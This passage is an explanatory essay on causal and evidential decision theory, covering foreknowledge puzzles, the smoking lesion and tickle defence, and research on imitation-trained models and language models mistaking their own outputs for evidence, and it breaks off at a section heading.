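David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, thought that your credence in an outcome should normally equal its objective chance, if you know that chance. He called this the Principal Principle, and made an exception for *inadmissible evidence*, which is direct news of how a chance process turns out. If a crystal ball shows a coin landing heads, you should expect heads even if you know the coin is fair. The warning about your illness is also inadmissible evidence, if illness is a matter of chance.

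It is less clear how Lewis's decision theory should handle such evidence. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things you care about depend on what you do. If the Ks are the three kinds of susceptibility, the formula gives −4.3 and −10. But suppose that nobody has a hidden susceptibility, and that illness is pure chance, with probability 0.1 if you take the medicine and 0.5 if you don't. There is then only one K, and everything depends on how you work out V. If you use the chances, you get −2 and −5, as if you had never heard the warning. If you use your credences after the warning, you get −11 and −10.

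Lewis didn't choose between these, so he has no recommendation about the medicine. He set foreknowledge aside as a special case, "about which I, at least, have no firm views", and thought it much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. In a 1982 letter he wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in such cases.

Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that Lewis can't avoid the question so easily. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin for free. You win $100 if you bet on heads and it lands heads, and $50 if you bet on tails and it lands tails. An informant with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time.

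| | Expected value from the chances | Expected value from the informant |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

If you have to bet, you should bet on tails by Lewis's own policy on inadmissible evidence. Now suppose you may also decline to bet. Then you learn from the informant only how the coin lands *if* you bet. Lewis insisted that CDT must not use probabilities conditional on your own act, so he seems to be left with the chances, which favour heads. It would be strange if the option of turning down a free bet changed which side you should bet on. The alternatives are to bet on heads in both cases, which ignores the crystal ball, or on tails in both, which Price takes to conflict with CDT.

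Price thinks you should follow the evidence. For the medicine, this means comparing people who heard the warning and took it with people who heard the warning and refused, which gives −11 and −10 respectively. He also proposes an account of causation that would make CDT agree. Ned Hall had suggested treating chance as an expert on what to believe, so that no evidence is inadmissible and the crystal ball changes the coin's chances. Price suggests treating causation as an expert on what your acts are evidence for. On this view, B depends causally on A if an expert deliberating about A would take doing A to change the probability of B. After the warning, you are certain to be ill whatever you do, so for you the illness no longer depends causally on the medicine.

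The drawback of this proposal is that whether a medicine works depends on who has heard what. A friend who hasn't heard the warning can be right that the medicine would probably help you, while you are right that it wouldn't. Stern notes that few if any causal decision theorists accept that causation is subjective in this way. Price can reply that you may keep an objective notion of causation, as long as you don't let it guide your choice where it conflicts with your evidence. This makes his position easier to accept as metaphysics, but he then needs a separate argument that you should follow your evidence in those cases.

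### Rules for combining the two steps

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek suggested that the dispute between CDT and EDT is about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about. If you think of your options as interventions, you can use the EDT formula and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends this approach to crystal balls and time travel. His rule is to intervene first and then condition on everything you know, including foreknowledge. For the medicine, this is the calculation that gives −11 for taking it and −10 for refusing, so you refuse.

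Stern shows that the same rule can recommend pointless acts. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight, break down the door if he needs to, and steal what he can. Your crystal ball shows your own front door broken tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, but that would hurt your foot a little. If you don't, the burglar almost certainly will, and if you do, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1 in 1,000. Hitchcock's rule therefore recommends kicking down the door. But the burglar chooses by rolling a die, so kicking down your door has no effect on which house he picks.

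Gallow makes a similar objection with Christmas presents. One of two gifts contains a toy and the other coal, and an oracle says that the gift you put a sticker on has the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should put the sticker on your own gift, and even pay to do so. Someone who could see through the wrapping would think you were wasting your money.

Stern's solution is to treat your act as an intervention and also to treat the foretold fact as if something outside the model had set it. In the burglary case, this cuts the arrows into the broken door. The state of the door then has no bearing on the burglar's choice, and you have no reason to kick. In the medicine case, it cuts the arrows into the illness from both susceptibility and medicine. You are ill whatever you do, and the figures are again −11 and −10.

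Stern thinks that a genuine choice has to be independent of whatever you treat as settled. While deliberating, you should therefore ignore the possibility that you will be ill because of what you are about to choose, though Stern is explicit that you shouldn't actually believe your illness has nothing to do with the medicine. But 200 of the 300 people who hear the warning will be ill because they refuse a medicine that would have worked, and under Stern's rule they would ignore this when deciding.

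The problem is clearer if the medicine is a perfect cure, because then everyone who hears the warning is ill only because they refused the medicine. Setting the illness from outside still gives −11 for taking the medicine and −10 for refusing it, so you would refuse a certain cure because you are going to be ill. Gallow gives an even starker example, in which you can have either $1 or $100 and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold that gain fixed, the $1 is just as good as the $100.

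### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT. He agrees with Price that it would be absurd to ignore a crystal ball. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and an oracle tells you that it will land tails. If you used only the chances, you would expect to gain $25, and you would make a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow thinks this reasoning is mistaken about what would happen if you bet. How the coin lands doesn't depend on whether you bet, so you should assume that it would still land tails if you did. You would then lose $50, so CDT gives the right answer, which is not to bet.

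The illness is different because it depends on what you do. You know that you will be ill, but not that you would be ill whatever you did. Gallow recommends imagining that you are watching a friend make the same decision, and that you have better information than she does. If she hears the warning and refuses the medicine, there is an 80% chance that the medicine would have kept her well. If she takes it, you know that she is untreatable and has wasted 1. So whichever she chooses, the other act would probably have been better.

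As a result, the figure of −4.3 doesn't stay put while you deliberate. Let c be your credence, after the warning, that you will take the medicine. You are untreatable for certain if you take it and with probability 1/5 if you don't, so taking it is worth

−1 − 10 × (c + (1 − c)/5) = −3 − 8c.

You began with a credence c of 1/2 that you would take the medicine. The warning lowers c to 1/6, because only 50 of the 300 people who hear it take the medicine, and the medicine's value is then −4.3. As you make up your mind to take it, c rises and the medicine looks worse. Once c is above 7/8, refusing looks better, and when c reaches 1, the medicine's value is −11. If you then lean towards refusing, c falls and the medicine looks better again.

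Good news has the opposite effect. In the *pauper's problem*, which Lewis discussed, a pauper learns that he will survive tomorrow's battle and wonders whether to spend his savings on armour. With Gallow's numbers, buying is better if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy, and keeping the money is better otherwise, so whichever he expects to do seems right. The medicine works the same way if the source tells you that you will stay *well*. The source tells 700 of the 1,000 people this, and 200 of them are well only because they took the medicine. Taking it is then worth −1 and refusing about −2.9. But if you were already sure you would refuse, you could conclude that you were immune.

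Gallow thinks it is a defect in CDT that its advice depends on what you expect to do, but points out that this defect is old. In *Death in Damascus*, you must go to either Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. As soon as you decide on one city, you have reason to prefer the other. This case involves a prediction but no foreknowledge. Elsewhere, Gallow has proposed revisions of CDT to deal with such cases, but here he defends only its judgments about which act would do more good.

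He is right that "you will be ill" doesn't imply "you will be ill whatever you do", and this refutes the simplest argument for refusing, but it doesn't settle the decision. Nobody who has heard the warning has ever benefited from the medicine, and you know you won't be the first. Defenders of CDT have to give the same reply they give when told that one-boxers end up rich, which is that comparing different people doesn't show what your own act would achieve. You will probably find that reply as convincing here as in Newcomb's problem.

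### Is there anything to decide?

According to Gallow, Jack Spencer denies that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible, to protect CDT from cases like these. If he is right about the medicine case, no source could tell you what your choice will cause while leaving you free to make it. Even then, as Stern observes, people do trust psychics and crystal balls, and a theory of rational choice should be able to advise people whose beliefs are mistaken.

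On a related view, the warning could be genuine, but hearing it takes away your choice. In *The Chances of Choices* (2024), Stern considers the principle that a choice is genuine only if each option has the same chance. The warning makes the chances unequal by lowering the chance that you will take the medicine from 1/2 to 1/6. Stern therefore says that if you are sure the foretold illness depends on what you are choosing now, you aren't really choosing and the standards of practical rationality don't apply. He replies to Gallow's objections that it doesn't matter what you do in those cases, so his rule doesn't recommend anything foolish. If you are unsure, he says, you should choose as if the illness had some other cause.

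The reply protects the rule, but someone who has heard the warning and is holding a perfect cure still has to decide whether to swallow it. The reply implies that she has no reason to, which is hard to believe.

### A source that is right 90% of the time

Now suppose the source warns 90% of the people who will fall ill and, by mistake, 10% of those who won't. It warns 340 of the 1,000 people. Ninety of them take the medicine, and 45 of those fall ill. The other 250 refuse it, and 225 of those fall ill.

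| Method | Never wrong: take / refuse | 90% reliable: take / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the chances | −2 / −5 | −2 / −5 |
| Intervene, then condition (Hitchcock; Price's figures are the same) | −11 / −10 | −6 / −9 |
| Condition, then intervene (Gallow) | −4.3 / −10 | −3.6 / −8.5 |
| Treat the illness as set from outside (Stern) | −11 / −10 | no single answer |

Hitchcock's rule and Price's recommendation to follow the evidence now both favour taking the medicine, because among people who have heard the warning, half of those who take it fall ill, compared with 90% of those who refuse. Lewis's exclusion still applies, because a fallible crystal ball also gives you news about how a chance process turns out.

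The second calculation becomes stable. Even if you are certain that you will take the medicine, taking it is worth −6 and refusing it about −7.2, so you no longer have a reason to change your mind. Imagining that you take the medicine and stay well is also less strange, because the source sometimes makes mistakes. But some strangeness remains. The calculation gives you a 26% chance of falling ill if you take the medicine, even though half of the people who hear the warning and take the medicine fall ill. It therefore still relies partly on situations in which you would have heard something else.

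Stern's rule is the hardest to extend, because an intervention normally fixes a variable completely. He suggests a weaker kind of manipulation that only changes the variable's probabilities, and admits that there are several ways to do this. One is to apply the overall rate of illness among people who hear the warning (270 of 340, or about 79%) to both acts. Taking the medicine then gives −8.9 and refusing gives −7.9. Another is to let the medicine keep some of its effect, in which case taking it can have the higher value.

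With these costs and chances, Hitchcock's rule therefore favours refusing only if the source is right more than about 98.6% of the time. Below that, you should take the medicine whether you condition first or intervene first. Few people could have good grounds for trusting a prophet that much.

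## The smoking lesion: what an agent already knows about itself

In the next hypothetical case, the evidence is your own desire to do something, which is more ordinary than a prophecy. Smoking is harmless, and smokers get cancer more often only because a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. If you would enjoy smoking, should you smoke?

In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Most people who accept this premise say you should smoke if you want to, since smoking causes neither the lesion nor cancer. But smoking is a sign of the lesion, so evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to recommend abstaining. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) count this against EDT.

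Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion. Of those 500, 90% feel the desire to smoke, compared with 10% of the other 500. Of the people who feel the desire, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't feel it.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire, smoke | 360 | 40 |
| Feel the desire, don't smoke | 90 | 10 |
| Don't feel the desire, smoke | 10 | 90 |
| Don't feel the desire, don't smoke | 40 | 360 |

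Of the 500 smokers, 370 have the lesion, and of the 500 non-smokers, 130 do. The chance of having the lesion is therefore 0.74 for a smoker and 0.26 for a non-smoker. Cancer develops in 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. Suppose smoking adds 1 to your utility and cancer subtracts 10.

| What you know about yourself | Chance of cancer: smoke / abstain | EDT: smoke / abstain | CDT: smoke / abstain |
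|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.62 / 0.28 | −5.2 / −2.8 | −3.5 / −4.5 |
| that you feel the desire | 0.73 / 0.73 | −6.3 / −7.3 | −6.3 / −7.3 |

If you know nothing about yourself, you should abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT. But among people who feel the desire to smoke, 360 of the 400 smokers have the lesion, and so do 90 of the 100 non-smokers. Once you know that you feel the desire, your chance of having the lesion is 0.9 whether or not you smoke. Learning about the desire is bad news, but abstaining gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so you should smoke according to EDT as well.

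### The tickle defence

According to the *tickle defence* of EDT, anyone who really faces this choice knows about the desire. The name comes from the idea that the lesion produces an urge you can feel, like a tickle. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, places the tickle on the causal path between the gene, which plays the part of the lesion, and smoking:

lesion → desire → smoking

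lesion → cancer

If you already know whether you have the desire to smoke, learning whether you smoke gives you no further evidence about the lesion. The standard way to say this is that the desire *screens off* smoking from the lesion.

Let E be the fact that you feel the desire, and L(E) the fact that you have noticed it. The defence needs L(E), because you can only condition on what you've learned. So it amounts to claiming that an agent must include her own epistemic state in the model. In this version of the story, it's hard to see how you could fail to notice the desire, since you had to consult it to know that smoking was worth 1 to you.

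A real lesion might not produce any distinct feeling, so the philosopher Ellery Eells made the defence more general in the early 1980s. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). If she knows what she believes and wants, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. A proposition about her beliefs and desires is called a *metatickle*. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, added that the relevant beliefs and desires are the ones she has at the end of deliberation, because she acts on those.

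Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* gives the defence two premises. The first is that the lesion leads to smoking only through the beliefs and desires you have before you decide. The second is that you know those beliefs and desires well enough that smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. The defence doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 0.7, which lowers your expected utility by 7, so EDT favours smoking as long as smoking raises the chance of the lesion by less than 1/7. If smoking is worth 1 to you whether or not you feel the desire, you need to be about 94% sure that you feel it. At 90%, EDT would still recommend abstaining.

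### Why the theories agree in Demski's diagram

Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory for AI, extends the argument to any choice with the right causal structure. In *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, he objects that people often give CDT a causal diagram and EDT a set of probabilities without checking that the two are consistent. If both theories use the same diagram, CDT cuts the arrows into the act and EDT leaves them in place. The theories can then disagree only if the act gives the agent evidence about the act's direct causes, which it can't do if the agent already knows them all.

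In the later essay *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes the structure like this:

observations → epistemic state → act

The agent's observations fix her epistemic state, she knows what that state is, and her act depends on nothing else. Let s be the state, a the act, and w a full description of everything the act doesn't affect, including whether she has the lesion. Then

P(w | s, a) = P(w | s) × P(a | s, w) / P(a | s).

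If the act depends only on s, then P(a | s, w) equals P(a | s) for every w. The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(w | a, s) = P(w | s). Once she knows s, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening. This is coarsening at random applied to an act instead of a message, since the act is equally likely in every world she still thinks possible.

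Demski's proof also covers agents who randomise. He adds a decision node to the diagram, which sets the probability of each act and is the act's only direct cause. He assumes that the agent knows which probabilities she has settled on and gives every act at least some small probability. Demski proves that the same choices of probabilities are then stable under both theories, and calls the proof a version of the tickle defence.

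The result is unwelcome to people who prefer EDT because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. With this much self-knowledge, an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes, unless the predictor can foresee how her randomising will turn out. She also defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski accepts this and thinks other methods, such as updateless choice, should handle those problems.

You could object that EDT should evaluate the decision rather than the act that follows from it. If the lesion affects which decision you make, then the decision is evidence about the lesion, and the theories again give different answers. Demski grants that this would undo the result, but replies that an agent who already knows her decision can't sensibly condition on having made a different one. That seems right for an agent who has finished deliberating, but it doesn't explain how she reached her decision.

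Demski has since given up on the general approach, partly because of cases where what you see depends on what you would do, such as the blackmail letter discussed later.

### Deliberation that stops too early

Jeffrey's version of the defence relies on what you know when you finish deliberating. Brian Skyrms objected that you might stop deliberating before you know enough. He raised this about Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the smoking lesion.

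Suppose you start out without having examined your desires, so smoking raises your chance of having the lesion by 0.48, from 0.26 to 0.74. Let p be your credence that you will smoke. Skyrms assumed that p rises when smoking looks better and falls when abstaining does. He also assumed that the act becomes weaker evidence as you become surer of what you'll do. One simple formula with this property puts the difference in the chance of the lesion at

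0.48 × 4p(1 − p).

At p = 1/2, the difference is 0.48, well above 1/7, so abstaining looks better and p falls. When p reaches about 0.08, the difference is 1/7 and the two acts look equally good. You stop there, fairly sure but not certain that you'll abstain, because if p fell any further, smoking would look better and p would rise again. So EDT doesn't lead you to CDT's answer, though it would have if you had known yourself better.

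Huttegger changes the second assumption so that you keep examining yourself even when the two acts look equally good. The difference then falls below 1/7, smoking looks better, and p climbs to 1. You may lean towards abstaining at first and then change your mind. Huttegger argues that a tie is no reason to stop thinking while your act is still evidence about something you care about, because you may have more to find out.

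This is a good reply to Skyrms, but the model assumes that self-examination makes the difference disappear and doesn't show that it must. Huttegger admits that sometimes it won't, for example if you believe a predictor knows more than you do about how you make decisions.

### Influences the agent can't detect

Suppose the lesion also encourages smoking in a second way, which you can't feel. Among people who feel the desire, 84% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 44% of those without it. The overall smoking rate among people who feel the desire is 80%, as before. But your choice is now evidence about the lesion even when you know about your desire, because your chance of having the lesion is 0.945 if you smoke and 0.72 if you don't. EDT's values are −6.6 for smoking and −6.0 for abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. CDT's values are still −6.3 for smoking and −7.3 for abstaining,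 so it recommends smoking.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma. People sometimes slip when they carry out a choice. Unless a prisoner thinks her slips depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, knowing all of these won't screen off her act from the other prisoner's.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski constructs agents that can't know their own preferences. One part of each agent holds a model of the world that contains no information about the agent's preferences. Another part combines that model with the preferences to choose an act. The model also gets no information from the process of choosing. The preferences therefore affect what the agent does, but the agent can't condition on them. In the notation used here, E is true and L(E) is false.

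David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, and who may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, because any theory is too demanding for some people. Using CDT, for example, requires credences about all the relevant causal relationships. Huttegger adds that someone who suspects hidden influences on her choice doesn't see herself as acting with *integrity*, which means choosing only on the basis of her credences, her values and a decision rule she accepts.

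Huttegger is right that this is an uncomfortable way to see yourself, but it's also common. People trying to quit smoking often suspect that something other than their considered judgment affects what they do. They still have to decide. In the version where the influence is undetected, only CDT recommends smoking, which is harmless in this problem.

### Acts you are certain not to do

Being certain of your own choice also causes trouble. If you are certain that you'll abstain, the probability of cancer given that you smoke is zero divided by zero, so any number is consistent with your other credences. If you settle on 1, smoking looks worth −9, compared with −7.3 for abstaining. You then abstain, as you were certain you would, and never find out that the number was wrong. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* discusses the same problem with money. An agent that is sure it will take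 a $5 note can have an absurdly low expectation for the alternative, and so it takes the $5.

This is why Demski's proof requires every act to have at least a small probability. A causal decision theorist doesn't need this requirement, because she can work out the effects of smoking from the diagram however unlikely she is to smoke. The requirement helps EDT only if the occasional random act is independent of the lesion. If you smoke against your plan only when the lesion makes you give in, smoking is still evidence that you have the lesion.

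Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, argues that experience should also lead causal and evidential decision theory to agree. Suppose you play a coin-matching game against someone who sees your move first, so you always win 0. After every round, you might think that the other move would have won you 1. If you rely on this belief in the next round, you expect to win 1/2 by playing, so you would turn down a sure 1/4 and keep losing. Demski thinks a rational agent's beliefs about what her acts would achieve shouldn't contain errors that she could correct so easily. *Dutch-Booking CDT* adds that someone could take money from a causal decision theorist whose expectations for an act differ from the evidential ones.

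But the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely, and it is zero for acts she never performs. Demski calls this a major caveat. A causal and an evidential decision theorist can both predict the results of their own acts correctly and still choose differently, because neither ever tries the act the other chooses.

### Does the defence borrow causal knowledge?

Ahmed concludes from the tickle defence that if EDT gives the right answer about the lesion without mentioning causes, decision theory may not need causes at all. Ahmed also describes a bet in which an agent who reasons causally loses money. Suppose the past determines everything you do, and a slip of paper reads: "The past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2."

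| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better whether or not the statement is true, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, the statement is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, it's true and you win $1.

Critics reply that EDT succeeds in cases like the lesion only because its defenders use causal knowledge to decide what to condition on. They often argue this with medical data. Suppose doctors gave a drug for HIV mainly to the sickest patients:

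| | Treated: died | Untreated: died |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Less ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients died more often overall. If you relied on the overall figures in the bottom row, you would withhold a drug that works. Vassend calls this approach naive EDT. Sophisticated EDT conditions on how ill the patient is, just as the tickle defence conditions on the desire.

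Conditioning on everything you can measure can also go wrong. Suppose each patient may get two courses of the drug, with a blood test in between. Doctors assign the first course at random and base the second on the test result. If you ignore the test, the second course looks harmful, because sicker patients got it. If you only compare patients with the same result, you leave out whatever good the first course did by improving the result. Because the test result is another collider, this comparison also introduces a new bias. A patient who has a poor result despite treatment was probably sicker to begin with.

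To find the chance of death under a fixed plan for both courses, you have to weight the test results by how often they follow the first course:

Σ P(test result | first course) × P(death | first course, test result, second course).

This formula contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, so an evidential decision theorist can use it. The critic argues that you need the causal diagram to know that this is the right formula.

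An evidential decision theorist can answer that she never has to choose a formula, because she makes each choice when it comes up and conditions on what she knows then. She chooses the first course before there is a test result, and she can predict her own later choice. By the time she chooses the second course, she has seen the result. If her choices depend only on what she has seen, she gets the correct probabilities.

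This answer works, but it relies on her belief that her choices depend only on what she has seen. The doctors in the records may have noticed how a patient looked and written nothing down. To treat her decision differently from theirs, she needs a view about what caused each decision. A defender of EDT can call this a belief about probabilities, but in practice people get such beliefs by thinking about causes. Vassend argues that if the two sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. Vassend also thinks that a theory of rational action should identify the right act and explain *why* it is better.

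The critics therefore have a strong case that agents need causal knowledge to form their credences. Causal decision theorists claim that the rule for choosing has to mention causes as well, but the critics' case doesn't show this.

### Adding the agent's theory to the diagram

The arguments so far leave it unclear where in the diagram the agent's reasoning belongs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents this reasoning with two separate variables, the decision theory the agent follows and her *subjective model*, which contains her beliefs about the world. Each variable in the diagram is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, so a population of agents is a probability distribution over such sets.

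In this diagram, the agent's theory, her subjective model and the lesion all have arrows into smoking. But if she follows EDT or CDT, her theory and model completely determine what she does. Sjölander points out that the lesion can therefore affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory. This assumes that the lesion doesn't affect anyone's theory or model, though the diagram can include those arrows too. On that assumption, the figures of 0.74 and 0.26 must come from people who don't choose by calculating, so an agent who does calculate has good reason to doubt that the figures apply to her.

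Sjölander's own definition of EDT doesn't use this reason. Under that definition, EDT agents compare the average results of smokers and non-smokers in the whole population, while CDT agents compare the average result if everyone smoked with the average result if nobody did. Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which each agent does what she expects to be best for her in particular. To rank the theories, Sjölander asks what the average result would be if a policy-maker got everyone to follow the same one.

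Suppose smoking is worth 1 to people who feel the desire and −0.5 to people who don't.

| Theory that everyone follows | Who smokes | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | nobody | −4.5 |
| CDT | everybody | −4.25 |
| personal decision theory | people who feel the desire | −4 |

Sjölander proves that this ranking holds in general, apart from ties, if agents' subjective models are correct and their decision theory affects their results only through their acts. For personal decision theory, a "correct" model means that each agent knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, so it isn't surprising that nobody can do better.

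The comparison with EDT is also less damaging than it looks. If evidential decision theorists conditioned on whether they felt the desire, those who felt it would smoke, the others would abstain, and the average would be −4. Causal decision theorists who did the same would also average −4. In this example, using what you know about yourself matters more than which of the two theories you follow. Sjölander suspects that some authors already had individual results in mind when they described these theories, but found no clear statement of this in the literature.

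Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion because the predictor may be able to detect which decision theory the agent follows. In Sjölander's diagram, this adds an arrow from the agent's theory to the prediction, so adopting EDT could put the million dollars in the box. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT has a higher average payoff than EDT only if following CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than 0.001. The lesion has no such arrow pointing into it, because adopting EDT can't remove a lesion.

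## The imitator: a system that takes its own guess as evidence

A smoker's choice can be evidence about her lesion because the lesion may have influenced it. A machine that learns by imitation can easily make the mistake of treating a choice as evidence about a factor that had no influence on it, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always picks that box. You record many of her games, noting which box she picked and what was in it, but not what she knew. You then train a model to predict what comes next in these records, and let it play by acting on its predictions. The expert picked each box in half of the records, so the model picks at random.

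Suppose it picks the left box. Whenever the expert picked left, the prize was on the left. If the model reads its own pick in the same way, it calculates

P(prize on left | left picked) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 inside the brackets are the expert's chances of picking left when the prize is on the left and when it's on the right. They don't apply to the model, which didn't know where the prize was. If it treats its pick as an intervention, it cuts the arrow from the prize to the pick, and these two factors drop out:

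P(prize on left | do(left picked)) = 1/2.

Conditioning also gives 1/2 if the evidence includes who made the pick, because the model picks left half the time wherever the prize is.

Now suppose the prize is worth $100 and the frog is worth nothing. The model can pay $5 to look inside the box it has picked before making its final choice.

| How the model reads its own pick | Expected value without looking | Expected value with a look | Decision | Real average result |
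|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the expert's | $100 | $95 | decline | $50 |
| as an intervention | $50 | $95 | accept | $95 |

Let E be the fact that the prize is on the left. The expert's pick is evidence of E only because she has learned E. When the model picks, nobody has learned E, so its pick is not evidence of E. In general, someone else's act can reveal what she knew, but your own act can't reflect knowledge you lacked when you chose it. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain. The brain is thought to send the senses a copy of each movement command, which helps distinguish sensations caused by your own movements from those caused by outside events and may be why you can't tickle yourself.

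### Gaining confidence from a loss

The error can also survive contrary evidence. In a second example, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but picks it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. If it reads its pick like the expert's, its credence that machine 3 is the best becomes

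(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

If the imitator treats its pick as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out, and the result is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, or about 8%. The first imitator started at 1/5, and the loss made it more confident in machine 3 when it should have become less confident.

Ortega and colleagues show three games of twenty rounds for each method, in which machine 1 is the best machine. The imitator that conditioned on its own picks settled on machine 3 in one game, where it won only five times, and on machine 2 in another. The imitator that intervened was mostly picking machine 1 by the end of each game. Six games are weak evidence on their own, but the results agree with the calculation.

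### Two ways to train the error away

You can't delete the unwanted factors from a trained model, because it only outputs a probability for what comes next. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts the expert's pick and then makes its own. The expert reveals what she would have picked, and the training penalises the model for giving that pick a low probability. The game then continues from the model's pick. Since the model's picks in these games have no connection with what the expert knows, it learns not to treat them as evidence of what she knows.

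This requires an expert who is available during training. Records of her past games aren't enough, however many you have. If the model goes right where she went left, the record of that game can't show what would have happened next. You could switch to a record of a game in which she started by going right, but the prize may be in a different place in that game.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested retraining a model on the results of its own play, a remedy that doesn't need an expert. Their game has a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never change, while the other five are random in each game. A small model was trained on the play of experts who always knew the whole code. The model had no information about the five random settings, but it had been trained only on successful attempts, so it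 predicted that its own would succeed too.

The researchers then let the model play, marked its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. The measured gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 is perfect. It opened the padlock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3%), so the retraining mainly corrected its predictions. Marking the failures matters because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a model on its own output as if it were more expert text will only confirm its delusions.

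Douglas and colleagues also describe a similar mistake about the future. In a card game, playing three diamonds in a row wins for certain, and starting with a heart wins half the time. A model learns from players who choose at random. Two thirds of their wins started with a heart, because few who started with a diamond played two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with a heart. It treats its first card as evidence about how well someone else would play the rest, although it would have played the other two diamonds correctly itself.

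### A language model's own answers

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, based on the text so far, including what it has written itself. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so the model then takes its own guess as evidence that Maxwell did. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and large otherwise.

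The closest test so far is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice that supposedly came from another model.

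Over 2,000 questions, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden. The first answer came from the same model with the same information, so seeing it was no reason to be more confident.

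The model did more than copy the answer it saw. In an easier task, the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, and it changed 74.5% of these answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. When they told it that the visible answer to a latitude question came from a different model, seeing the answer no longer made much difference. It changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

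This last result doesn't fit the two-box story well. A model that mistakes its own guess for an expert's should give about as much weight to someone else's guess, but this one gave weight only to its own. Kumaran and colleagues think it has a drive to be consistent. They also suggest that it treats a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. This second explanation is closer to Ortega and colleagues' idea.

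In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's reply. Tsui attributes this to the examples that teach such models to converse, which almost never show a writer correcting their own mistake, so the models learn to continue without correcting mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears, because a model answers a user's mistake in a new message but has to interrupt itself to correct its own. Most of the mistakes were also planted, not made by the models themselves. When the models' own real mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

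### Errors that lead to more errors

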